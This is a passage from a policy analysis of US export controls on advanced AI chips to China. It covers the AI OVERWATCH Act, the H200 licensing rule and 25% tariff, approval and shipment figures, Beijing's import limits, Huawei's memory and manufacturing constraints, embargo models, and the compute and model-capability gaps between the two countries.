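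The ban would bind the president more than a certification requirement would, because it holds until it expires or Congress repeals it. A certification only requires the administration to sign a statement, and an administration that wants the sale will probably find grounds to sign. Banks presents the act as confirming Trump's own policy on the most advanced chips. This makes the act easier for Trump to accept, but it also means the ban forbids little that BIS currently allows.

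Trump could still refuse to sign the defence bill, but a veto would delay much more than the chip rules. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that he may have to bargain. Bargaining may already have changed the package. Chris McGuire, the former official, told Reuters that the MATCH Act, a companion measure on chipmaking equipment, was softer than the original but would still stop China from buying several important tools it can get now.

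Fixed limits take away some of the flexibility that BIS needs. A statute that names a class of chips becomes outdated like any other threshold, and Congress amends laws more slowly than BIS revises rules. The statute also stops American negotiators from using the controls as leverage in talks with China, as they have done before. Supporters of the act regard this as its purpose, but an administration trying to secure rare earths may see it as a drawback.

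The 18-month term limits both the benefit and the damage. In the earlier hypothetical, where a chip keeps 64% of its value to a buyer after a year's delay, it would keep about half after 18 months. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the minimum period will end in June 2028, seven months before Trump's term does. Unless Congress extends the ban, Trump, who approved the H200, could then approve Blackwell chips too.

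## The H200 licences and China's turn to its own chips

The AI OVERWATCH Act would add conditions to a permission that has so far led to few sales. In December 2025 President Trump agreed that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and BIS wrote the decision into its rules within six weeks. The chips took another seven months to arrive in quantity, and Nvidia stopped shipping them three months after that. Much of the delay came from the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips.

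### What the January 2026 rule allows

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just fits, at about 20,900 and 6,000, which suggests that BIS drew the limits around these two products. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fit earlier limits, but it cannot do the same here because a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

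McGuire writes in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that the new limit allows chips 13 times as powerful as before. That figure is right if the old limit was a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,600, the lowest at which a chip could need a licence in 2023. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20.

The number of chips is also limited. For each model, a company may send China at most half of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS's introduction to the rule counts chips and the legal text counts TPP, but for a single model the two give the same answer. According to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, American sales count from the chip's launch. A chip made only for China, like the H20, would therefore have an allowance of zero. McGuire estimates the H200's allowance at about a million chips, and CNAS (2026), a Washington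 think tank, at almost 900,000.

A cap of this kind rises with American sales. McGuire calculates that China could buy 2.5 million GB300s, a Blackwell product, if BIS applied the same formula to them in 2027.

The exporter must also promise that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. It must promise that the buyer will keep out military users, including those who would connect remotely, and that a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass the weights of models trained on them to customers it has not disclosed.

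McGuire doubts that exporters can make some of these promises credibly. HBM is so scarce that extra chips for China probably leave less of it for others, and the most likely buyers are cloud companies with links to the Chinese military. BIS would also struggle to prove that an exporter knowingly made a false promise. McGuire concludes that the rule would block most or all exports if BIS applied it faithfully, but would address none of the original concerns if applied loosely.

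Finally, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' computing power, memory and link speed. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another. The tests would catch a chip more powerful than the licence allows, but they don't address McGuire's main worry, which is who will use the chips.

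### How the 25% payment works

The payment to the government is separate from BIS's rule. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces it to a presidential proclamation issued the same week, which puts a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere.

TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan, so a chip sold to China would not normally pass through the United States. But BIS reviews licence applications case by case only for exports from the United States, and it still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from anywhere else. The laboratory must also test the chips in the United States. Nvidia therefore has to bring them into the country, where the government can tax them as imports, before sending them to China.

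The detour lets the government argue that it is charging an ordinary import tariff rather than an export tax, which the Constitution bans. A court might not accept this argument. JD Supra describes Trump's December announcement as permission to sell "in exchange for a 25% fee", which sounds much more like a charge for exporting.

### From 3.4 million chips to none

On 24 February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In May, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten companies to buy them but none had received any. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that shipments had begun but amounted to a "very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial"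 (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

The committee released the licensing records on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, they show that BIS approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Exporters had asked to send more than 3.4 million, so BIS approved about a quarter. The total for both companies was close to CNAS's estimate of how many H200s alone the cap allowed, though Nvidia described its approvals as covering "limited volumes".

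Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its autumn quarter, or about 80,000 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each. That estimate is consistent with a separate Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Requested by exporters, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| Approved by BIS in the same months | About 879,000 |
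| Sold by Nvidia, August to October 2026 | About 80,000, at an assumed $30,000 each |
| In Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter | None |

Fewer than one in ten of the approved chips had therefore reached a customer in China when Nvidia stopped. McGuire told Reuters it was "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" went to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That percentage is correct for approved chips, since Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,000. But the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and they do not show who received the chips Nvidia delivered later.

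### When the approvals began

In February an official said that nothing had been sold, while the House records cover approvals from December onwards. The two are compatible if BIS had issued licences that nobody had yet used, as the label "Approved, not shipped" suggests. They would conflict only if BIS had approved nothing by late February, which remains possible. The committee may have started its count in December because Trump made his announcement that month, and the first licence could have come much later. BIS applied a presumption of denial until 15 January, so an approval in December would have been an exception to its policy. The totals do not show the date of the first licence, which would settle the matter.

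BIS seems to have moved quickly once it began. Any application it approved under the new rule by the end of May had waited at most about 136 days. In the early 2026 survey of technology companies, firms that mainly exported to China reported a median wait of 210 days. This comparison makes BIS look somewhat faster than it was, because it leaves out the applications that were still waiting.

In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that Kessler had pressed staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of that report, says he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. The Commerce Department responded that its January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements"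 on applicants.

The Information's sources were anonymous, and its report appeared during the scandal over Huang, when officials had reason to distance themselves from the sales. Still, the report fits earlier accounts that licensing was controlled from the top and that applications for China waited until BIS's leaders had decided their policy. They had already decided on the H200, so the same central control could make its licensing faster. If this is right, the long average waits reflect priorities as well as a shortage of staff.

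### Beijing's import limits

A sale needed China's approval as well as America's. In January 2026, the month of BIS's rule, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, according to CSIS, and the government told technology companies to halt their orders. Exporters kept applying to BIS, perhaps to be ready if Beijing relented.

It partly did so in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China approved its first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, and that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The House records list 150,000 for Tencent, but that figure includes AMD's chips. The 10,000 chips that several companies obtained would be a tenth of a 100,000-chip allowance.

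Few places meet both governments' conditions. Beijing wanted most of the chips kept outside the mainland, while BIS's rule allows sales only to users in China or Macau and keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere. Beijing would have let a Chinese company put its H200s in Malaysia, for example, but the company probably would not have received an American licence. Hong Kong is the obvious place that could satisfy both governments, because American export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020.

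The dates suggest that Beijing decided when sales began. BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips by May, but Nvidia's shipments were trivial until July and reached $2.4 billion in the quarter when China started to let them in. Policy lag can therefore affect a loosened restriction as well as a new one. If a chip keeps 64% of its value to the buyer after a year's delay, as in the earlier hypothetical, it would lose about a quarter of its value in the eight months from Trump's announcement to Beijing's first approvals. Rents for Hopper chips rose in 2026, so the real loss was probably smaller.

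### Why Nvidia stopped

The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Kress announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. According to Deccan Chronicle, Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke only in general terms of "national security dynamics" changing the company's market.

The timing suggests that Nvidia stopped selling H200s to China because of American politics. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the announcement came days after Huang's resignation, a day after BIS's rule on rented computing and on the same day as Nvidia's new board committee on national security. Nvidia was under investigation and the business was small and unpopular, so it had good reason to give it up.

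Nvidia also had commercial reasons. During the shortage, it would have struggled to certify that sales to China delayed no American order. Beijing may have approved too few further imports to make the trade worthwhile. If either was the main cause, sales could resume when supply improves or Beijing approves more imports. If politics was the cause, they may not resume until the investigations end, and by then the H200 will be even older.

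### What China's own chips can do

Beijing could turn H200s away only because China had its own chips to use instead. Domestic substitution, the replacement of restricted imports with a country's own products, depends in China mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips. Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips.

Outsiders have to estimate how many AI chips Chinese factories make. CNAS calculated in January 2026 that 900,000 H200s would be more than twice China's expected production that year, which implies output equivalent to fewer than 450,000 H200s. By McGuire's figures, adding a million H200s would raise the AI computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250%, which implies the equivalent of about 400,000. The two estimates are close, but both come from opponents of the sales, whose argument is stronger if Chinese output is low.

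Their estimates imply that Chinese chips supplied roughly 83% of the new computing power in 2026, if China made the equivalent of 400,000 H200s and imported about 80,000 real ones. This share leaves out smuggled chips, older American products and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it overstates how far Chinese developers rely on domestic hardware. James's headline claim that homemade chips are cornering the market is plausible for lawful new purchases. But import limits helped produce that result, so it is weak evidence that customers prefer Chinese chips.

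*Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, an article from the British research institute BISI, puts the performance of Huawei's best chips at 60–70% of the H200's. It also calls the H200 six times as powerful as anything Huawei had proposed, and both claims cannot be true. Sixfold is roughly the gap between the H200 and Nvidia's H20, so the author may have mixed up two comparisons. Even at 60–70%, Huawei is well behind Nvidia's recent products. The H200 has about 44% of the TPP of a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so Huawei's best would have 26–31%. Nvidia's Rubin family widens the gap further.

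A developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it has enough electricity and manufacturers can make enough chips. In China, electricity is easier to get than the chips.

### Manufacturing and memory

SMIC, China's most advanced contract manufacturer, makes processors without the best lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light because its short wavelength can print very fine patterns in one pass. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the United States persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel the licence for an EUV machine that ASML was to supply to SMIC. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on the Entity List.

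SMIC has to build up the finest patterns in several passes because its machines are older. Each pass takes machine time and can spoil chips through misalignment. If a process needs 30 extra passes and each pass ruins 1% of the chips, about 26% are lost. SMIC can still make advanced processors, but it gets fewer from the same machines and each one costs more.

Huawei's shortage of HBM is probably worse than its shortage of processors. In the SemiAnalysis forecast, CXMT's memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Huawei chips in 2026. Output depends on whichever component runs out first, so on these figures Huawei would sell no more chips even if SMIC doubled its production of processors.

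The SemiAnalysis forecast is lower than the estimates from CNAS and McGuire. If each Huawei chip equals 60–70% of an H200, 300,000 of them would equal about 200,000 H200s, half of what McGuire's figures imply. Foreign memory left over from the stockpile, chips from other Chinese designers, or higher-than-expected output at CXMT might fill part of the gap.

The memory shortage also makes imported H200s more valuable to China. Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM, so 900,000 of them would contain 5.4 million stacks, compared with the roughly 2 million that CXMT was forecast to make in 2026. The United States bars the sale of separate HBM stacks to China, but the H200 rule would have let in nearly three times CXMT's forecast output, attached to better processors than China's own.

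If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Beijing's limits on the H200 leave Chinese developers with less computing power without increasing Huawei's production. The limits make more sense as a precaution for later years, because developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips will be harder to win over when Huawei eventually has more to sell. Beijing may have let some H200s in and kept most outside the mainland as a compromise between developers' needs and Huawei's future market.

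### Producing at home because of a threat

Arad and Hillman (1979) studied this kind of choice in *Embargo threat, learning and departure from comparative advantage*. They asked when a small country should make something itself that it can import more cheaply, using the example of whether Israel should build its own warplanes.

The model has two periods. In the first, the country can import as much as it wants. In the second, a foreign supplier may impose an embargo, and the country would then have to rely on its own factories. Producing at home in the first period is wasteful in itself, but factories learn by producing, so goods will cost less to make if the embargo comes. Arad and Hillman assume that home production never becomes cheaper than imports, so without the threat of an embargo the country would produce nothing at home.

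Let c be the cost of making a unit at home today, P the import price, p the chance of an embargo and Q the number of units the country would need during one. Let k be the amount by which one more unit made today lowers the later cost of each unit. Leaving out interest and risk aversion, another unit is worth making at home as long as

p × Q × k > c − P

The right side is the money wasted today by not importing. The left side is the saving that the country expects to make later.

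Suppose a country can import a chip for $15,000 or make one for $20,000, and would need 2.5 million chips during an embargo. If it makes q hundred thousand chips today, each chip it makes later will cost $16,000 + $4,000/(1 + q).

| Chance of an embargo | Chips worth making at home today | Later cost of a home-made chip |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | None | $20,000 |
| 20% | 100,000 | $18,000 |
| 45% | 200,000 | $17,333 |
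| 80% | 300,000 | $17,000 |

The country starts to produce at home once the chance of an embargo passes 5%, even if no embargo ever comes. Because this decision depends on the risk its government sees, permission to import today reduces home production only if it also makes a future ban seem less likely. The H200 licences probably did little to reassure Beijing, because the United States had reversed its H20 policy so quickly in 2025. If Chinese buyers paid the 25% tariff, imports would also be more expensive and home production would waste less money.

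In Arad and Hillman's model, private companies do not produce enough, because a firm that makes the more expensive chip today bears the loss while the whole industry learns from it, so the government has to step in. They show that a production subsidy is better than a tariff, which also raises the price for everyone who uses the good. An import limit has a similar drawback, so Beijing's policy on the H200 is not the best choice under their model.

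Their model also leaves out stockpiling, on the assumption that the good is too costly to store or soon becomes obsolete. That assumption fits AI chips fairly well, because they lose value quickly, but it fits HBM and lithography machines badly. A country that can stockpile a good has less reason to make it in advance.

### When strict controls help the rival

In the embargo model, the supplier only poses a threat. A newer model by Yoon, Oh and colleagues (2026) treats export controls as a game in which each side adapts to the other. As Ansari summarises it, controls that are too strict speed up the rival's innovation, and those that are too lax allow evasion. The best policy would then lie in between.

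Evasion of lax rules is well documented, from the H800 to rented computing. The argument that strict rules backfire by spurring a rival's own chipmaking requires a larger effect than its supporters usually state. For a ban to leave the rival with more computing power, the rival must respond by making more than one extra chip of the same power for each chip blocked. Using McGuire's figures, refusing China a million H200s in 2026 would have backfired within the year only if it had raised Chinese output from 400,000 to more than 1.4 million, which the shortage of HBM made impossible.

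The effect of a ban could be different over a decade, because a factory built in response keeps producing. The supplier would then have a larger lead now but lose its lead later. Which matters more depends on how long the rival's factories take to catch up, and in lithography that may be very long.

The H200 case does not fit either side of this trade-off. American policy was fairly lax, but China's government turned most of the chips away, so Chinese companies had little chance to exploit the policy. A model that assumes the rival always wants the chips leaves out this possibility. It matters for American policy because one argument for selling the H200 was that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which can happen only if Beijing allows the sales.

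### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-sufficiency?

China wanted its own chip industry before the United States began the current series of controls. CSIS points to a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and a September 2015 roadmap that set targets for each type of equipment, including Chinese EUV machines before 2030. The first major American restriction in the series, on the telecommunications company ZTE, came in April 2018. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) cites China's goal of meeting 70% of its semiconductor demand from domestic production. American companies alone still supplied about half in 2024, so China was far from that goal.

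China also advanced furthest in industries that the United States did not restrict. It came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, and its electric car industry grew with help from Tesla, whose Shanghai factory trained local suppliers. In semiconductors, Bernstein analysts expected in September 2024 that China would beat the targets it set in 2015 for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. CSIS estimates that Chinese firms supplied only 9.6% of the chipmaking equipment bought in China in 2023, while Bernstein puts the share at 15%. CSIS concludes that technical difficulty predicts China's progress better than export controls do.

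This is good evidence that controls did not create the Chinese industry, but weaker evidence that they had no effect. The United States deliberately restricted the most difficult technologies, and lithography would have developed more slowly than solar cells under any policy. A fair test would compare Chinese progress in lithography with what it would have been without controls, which nobody can observe.

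The comparison with solar cells does not contradict Arad and Hillman's model, in which home production depends on the threat of an embargo, how fast a country learns and how large its cost disadvantage is. A country can learn to make solar cells quickly, so it may produce far more of them than lithography machines even if it fears no embargo on solar cells. The early plans are harder to interpret. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in 2002, so Chinese officials may have feared a wider ban in 2006. But the model uses the risk as the government sees it, so almost any drive for self-sufficiency will fit if we can assume afterwards that the government feared an embargo.

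The memory manufacturer YMTC is a clearer case. In 2019 it began a campaign to remove American products from its supply chain, which occupied more than 800 people full-time at the company and its suppliers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC then, and CSIS attributes the campaign to fear of future ones. As the embargo model predicts, fear of a restriction can start a search for substitutes even if the United States never imposes it.

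China's desire for substitutes does not give it the means to make them. Research spending by its leading equipment companies grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. CSIS suggests that the earlier restrictions raised China's ambition without cutting it off from foreign parts and experts, whereas those of 2022 and 2023 removed that help when Chinese companies were already investing nearly as much as they could usefully absorb. CSIS acknowledges that other explanations also fit its data, including the rush to import foreign machines, which would have reduced orders for Chinese ones. In another analysis, CSIS states less cautiously that the controls have "induced China to accelerate" its efforts.

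South Korea offers a comparison outside the US-China rivalry. In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports of certain materials to South Korea, which then subsidised local production. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, found that Korean companies capable of making these materials increased their tangible assets, such as buildings and machinery, but not their research spending. The companies seem to have expanded production of what they already knew how to make. Because the subsidies followed the controls so closely, the result reflects the effects of both.

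Korea's experience counts against the idea that strict controls mainly speed up innovation, at least in the first few years. It also suggests that Chinese companies will respond fastest in older chips and the kind of processors SMIC already makes, where they can build more factories as long as they have the machines. In advanced HBM and EUV lithography, they do not yet have the knowledge that the Korean firms started with, so money for new buildings will help them much less.

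## How much the controls have slowed China and how long they need to last

China has roughly a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, but its best models trail American ones by only a few months. Supporters of the controls cite the gap in computing power, while critics cite the small gap between models. Both measurements are rough, and they conflict less than they seem to.

### The gap in computing power

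*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI tracks the chips through customs records, which works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

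Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure because it counts what companies own. It divides each manufacturer's estimated sales among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

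Smuggled chips could account for much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by TPP. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, so Chinese companies' recorded share of 5% was about 1 million. Adding the smuggled chips raises China's share to about 8%, with a range of 6% to 13%.

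China may also have computing power that nobody outside the country has found. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on Chinese systems cover only verified ones, so they are a lower bound. Satellite images help with the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based partly on its cooling equipment and whether the fans appear to be turning. That is about 7% of the computing power of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, so even a large error would leave Huawei's site far behind.

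Official Chinese figures are close to the foreign estimates. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) reports 2,592 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second) of AI computing capacity at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if measured in 16-bit operations, or 1.3 million if measured in 8-bit operations.

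The growth rate matters more than the total. China's capacity grew about 2.5-fold in a year. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that quarterly chip sales have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. So even by its own figures, China is at best keeping pace with global growth.

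A Chinese estimate more favorable to China comes from an academician quoted by Li (2026) in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, who gives China 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%. This estimate uses a different measure. It appears to count computers of every kind, most of which the chip controls do not restrict.

### The gap between models

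Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of model ability. On this index, Chinese models have trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

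These figures are less precise than they sound. The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on the index, but Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, eight points would take about seven months. Either progress was faster in 2026 or the estimated lag depends on the method. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models come out at intervals, so a lag measured to the next stronger model differs from one measured to the next weaker model or to a trend line.

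Percentages can make the gap look smaller still. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the top American and Chinese models are only 2.7% apart. Stanford and Epoch use different scales, but on Epoch's index, where leading models scored about 150 at the end of 2025, a 2.7% gap would equal three to four months of progress. All such comparisons also exclude unreleased models.

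Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee in June that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win state support or excuse a weak product, so figures given in private are more useful.

In a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). By TPP, the allocation is about 9,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million in 2025. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, so the full gap is smaller than these numbers suggest, but still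 very large.

### Why a large gap in chips produces a small gap in models

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose American developers have R times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If the requirement falls by a factor of A each year and Chinese computing power grows by a factor of g, Chinese developers can match today's American models after t years, where

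(A × g)ᵗ = R, or t = ln R / ln(A × g)

The table uses China's official growth rate, so g is 2.5.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Lag if the US has 7 times as much | 14 times as much | 28 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 16 months | 20 months |
| 10 times | 7 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 60 times | 5 months | 6 months | 8 months |

A sevenfold gap in computing power thus gives a lag of five to 12 months, close to the lag Epoch AI observes. By the same calculation, tighter controls that halved China's computing power would add only two to four months, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the gap.

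The formula assumes that Chinese developers learn of every improvement at once. American companies keep many methods secret, which lengthens the lag, but a follower can also learn from their products. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Feith accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it can help a follower catch up but does little to help it take the lead. The gap is also narrower than it appears in ownership and customs data, which count the chips Chinese developers rent abroad under other countries.

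Model design also saves computing power. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham examine LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 domestic chips. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that this cut training from 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations to about 10²⁵, which the chips could have completed in roughly 33 days. The model is competent but well below the leading ones.

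A successful final training run can hide a shortage of computing power for earlier experiments. Developers first test designs and data on smaller models, and the final run may use a fifth or less of a project's computing power. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final run for a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips and five days on 50,000 Nvidia GB300s. A laboratory with the Huawei chips can still finish the model but can run far fewer experiments along the way.

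Chinese companies need chips to serve users as well as to train models. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one copy takes only a few. Serving a billion people, however, takes a great many copies. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power to serve users and half for research, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese company can therefore build a model nearly as good as an American one and still lack the chips to sell it as widely. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though low prices also hold down Chinese revenue.

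Chinese developers partly avoid this problem by publishing their models, because customers then run them on their own chips, including American ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Huawei's chips are also better suited to running models than to training them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that matching one GB300 takes about three Huawei chips for serving users and eight to ten for training.

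### What China would have had without the controls

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of controls, and that the controls may have contributed by forcing China to build a cheaper industry of its own. But the gap might have closed completely if Chinese developers had been able to buy any chip they wanted. Measuring the effect of the controls requires comparing China's progress with what it would have been without them.

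Part of China's lag might exist even without the controls. Developers in European countries and Japan could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period, yet Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so access to chips was evidently not enough. But China has more AI engineers and larger internet companies than those countries, and would probably have done more with the same access.

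The controls' effect on China's computing power is easier to estimate, though still uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. This assumes Beijing would allow the imports. China's falling share of the world's computing power is also an imperfect measure of the controls' effect, because American companies were building data centres so fast that the share would probably have fallen anyway.

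Nvidia sold too few H200s to China to change much. The roughly 80,000 it sold in the autumn equal about five weeks of Huawei's 2026 output, which Epoch AI puts at 880,000 H100-equivalents. The 879,000 that BIS approved would have matched a full year's output. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) argues that even a few shipments give China time to develop its own chips. The Institute for Security and Technology expected the sales to ease Chinese shortages in the short term without changing China's plans for self-sufficiency.

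### Why the effect comes late

A control on sales leaves existing chips in place, so its effect grows as the rest of the world adds computing power. If the world's computing power grows 3.3-fold each year, a fixed stock of chips that makes up 10% of it today will make up 3% after a year, under 1% after two years and about 0.3% after three. Chinese companies could buy the H800 until the October 2023 rule. DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 used chips that were less than two years old, so they were a poor test of the rule's later effect.

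Huawei's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has delayed the effect of the December 2024 restriction. Epoch AI estimates that the remaining stockpile, together with HBM smuggled in 2025, will supply about 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026, after which the stockpile will be gone. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, compared with just under 4% in 2026. Because the number of chips Huawei makes nearly doubles in 2026, someone judging the rule by that year's production would probably conclude that it had failed.

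Export limits on lithography machines work even more slowly. The Netherlands has withheld EUV machines from China since 2019, when Chinese factories were not yet ready to make the most advanced chips. Seven years later, SMIC's best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into a given area as the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030.

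These forecasts could be wrong by a wide margin. In an estimate Feith cites, the Institute for Progress puts Huawei's 2026 output at only 1–2% of American production, while Epoch AI puts it at 4% of Nvidia's output and possibly as high as 6%. Estimates from January 2026 put China's total output at about half of what Epoch AI now attributes to Huawei alone.

### Chips, memory and machines compared

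A restriction lasts longest in practice when buyers cannot store, rent, smuggle or replace the goods.

| | AI chips | HBM | Chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Possible, but they lose value quickly | Easier, but old types may not fit new chips | Very effective, because machines keep producing |
| Renting abroad | Easy until November 2026 | Only inside a complete chip | Not directly, but a foreign factory could make the chips |
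| Smuggling | Common | Known, in smaller amounts | Difficult for large machines that need servicing |
| Replacing | More chips of a weaker type | Slower memory, then Chinese HBM | Older machines now, Chinese EUV probably after 2030 |

Chips are the easiest of the three to obtain despite a ban. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling, though trade records can disagree for innocent reasons. The legal rules on chips have also been the least stable of the three.

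High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to get, but Huawei has found a partial substitute. About half of its chips in 2026 are 950PRs, which probably use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. The 950PR works well for processing long prompts but less well for generating answers. Huawei also has a stockpile of Samsung memory, but it does not fit the company's newest design, so Huawei has to use it in an older chip.

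The memory restriction should matter less by 2028, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times Huawei's domestic supply of usable HBM, down from 73 times. But Nvidia's chips will do about nine times as much computing for each gigabyte of memory, so its total computing output would still be about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

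Equipment controls can last longest if governments impose them before the machines reach China. Chinese companies cannot download a substitute for a lithography machine. The ban on EUV machines has been in place since 2019, while the halt on H20 sales lasted three months. Feith calls equipment possibly the most important part of the controls, but warns of a possible gap that would let Chinese firms get advanced chips without the machines, by ordering them from factories such as TSMC's.

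### Strict controls and their critics

Feith argues that computing power is likely to decide the AI contest and that the United States can keep its advantage only if it closes the gaps in its export controls. He does not think American chip companies' market share in China is a good measure of success. Selling more chips there could help Chinese companies train better models, build stronger cloud services and sell both to other countries, at the expense of American developers and cloud companies.

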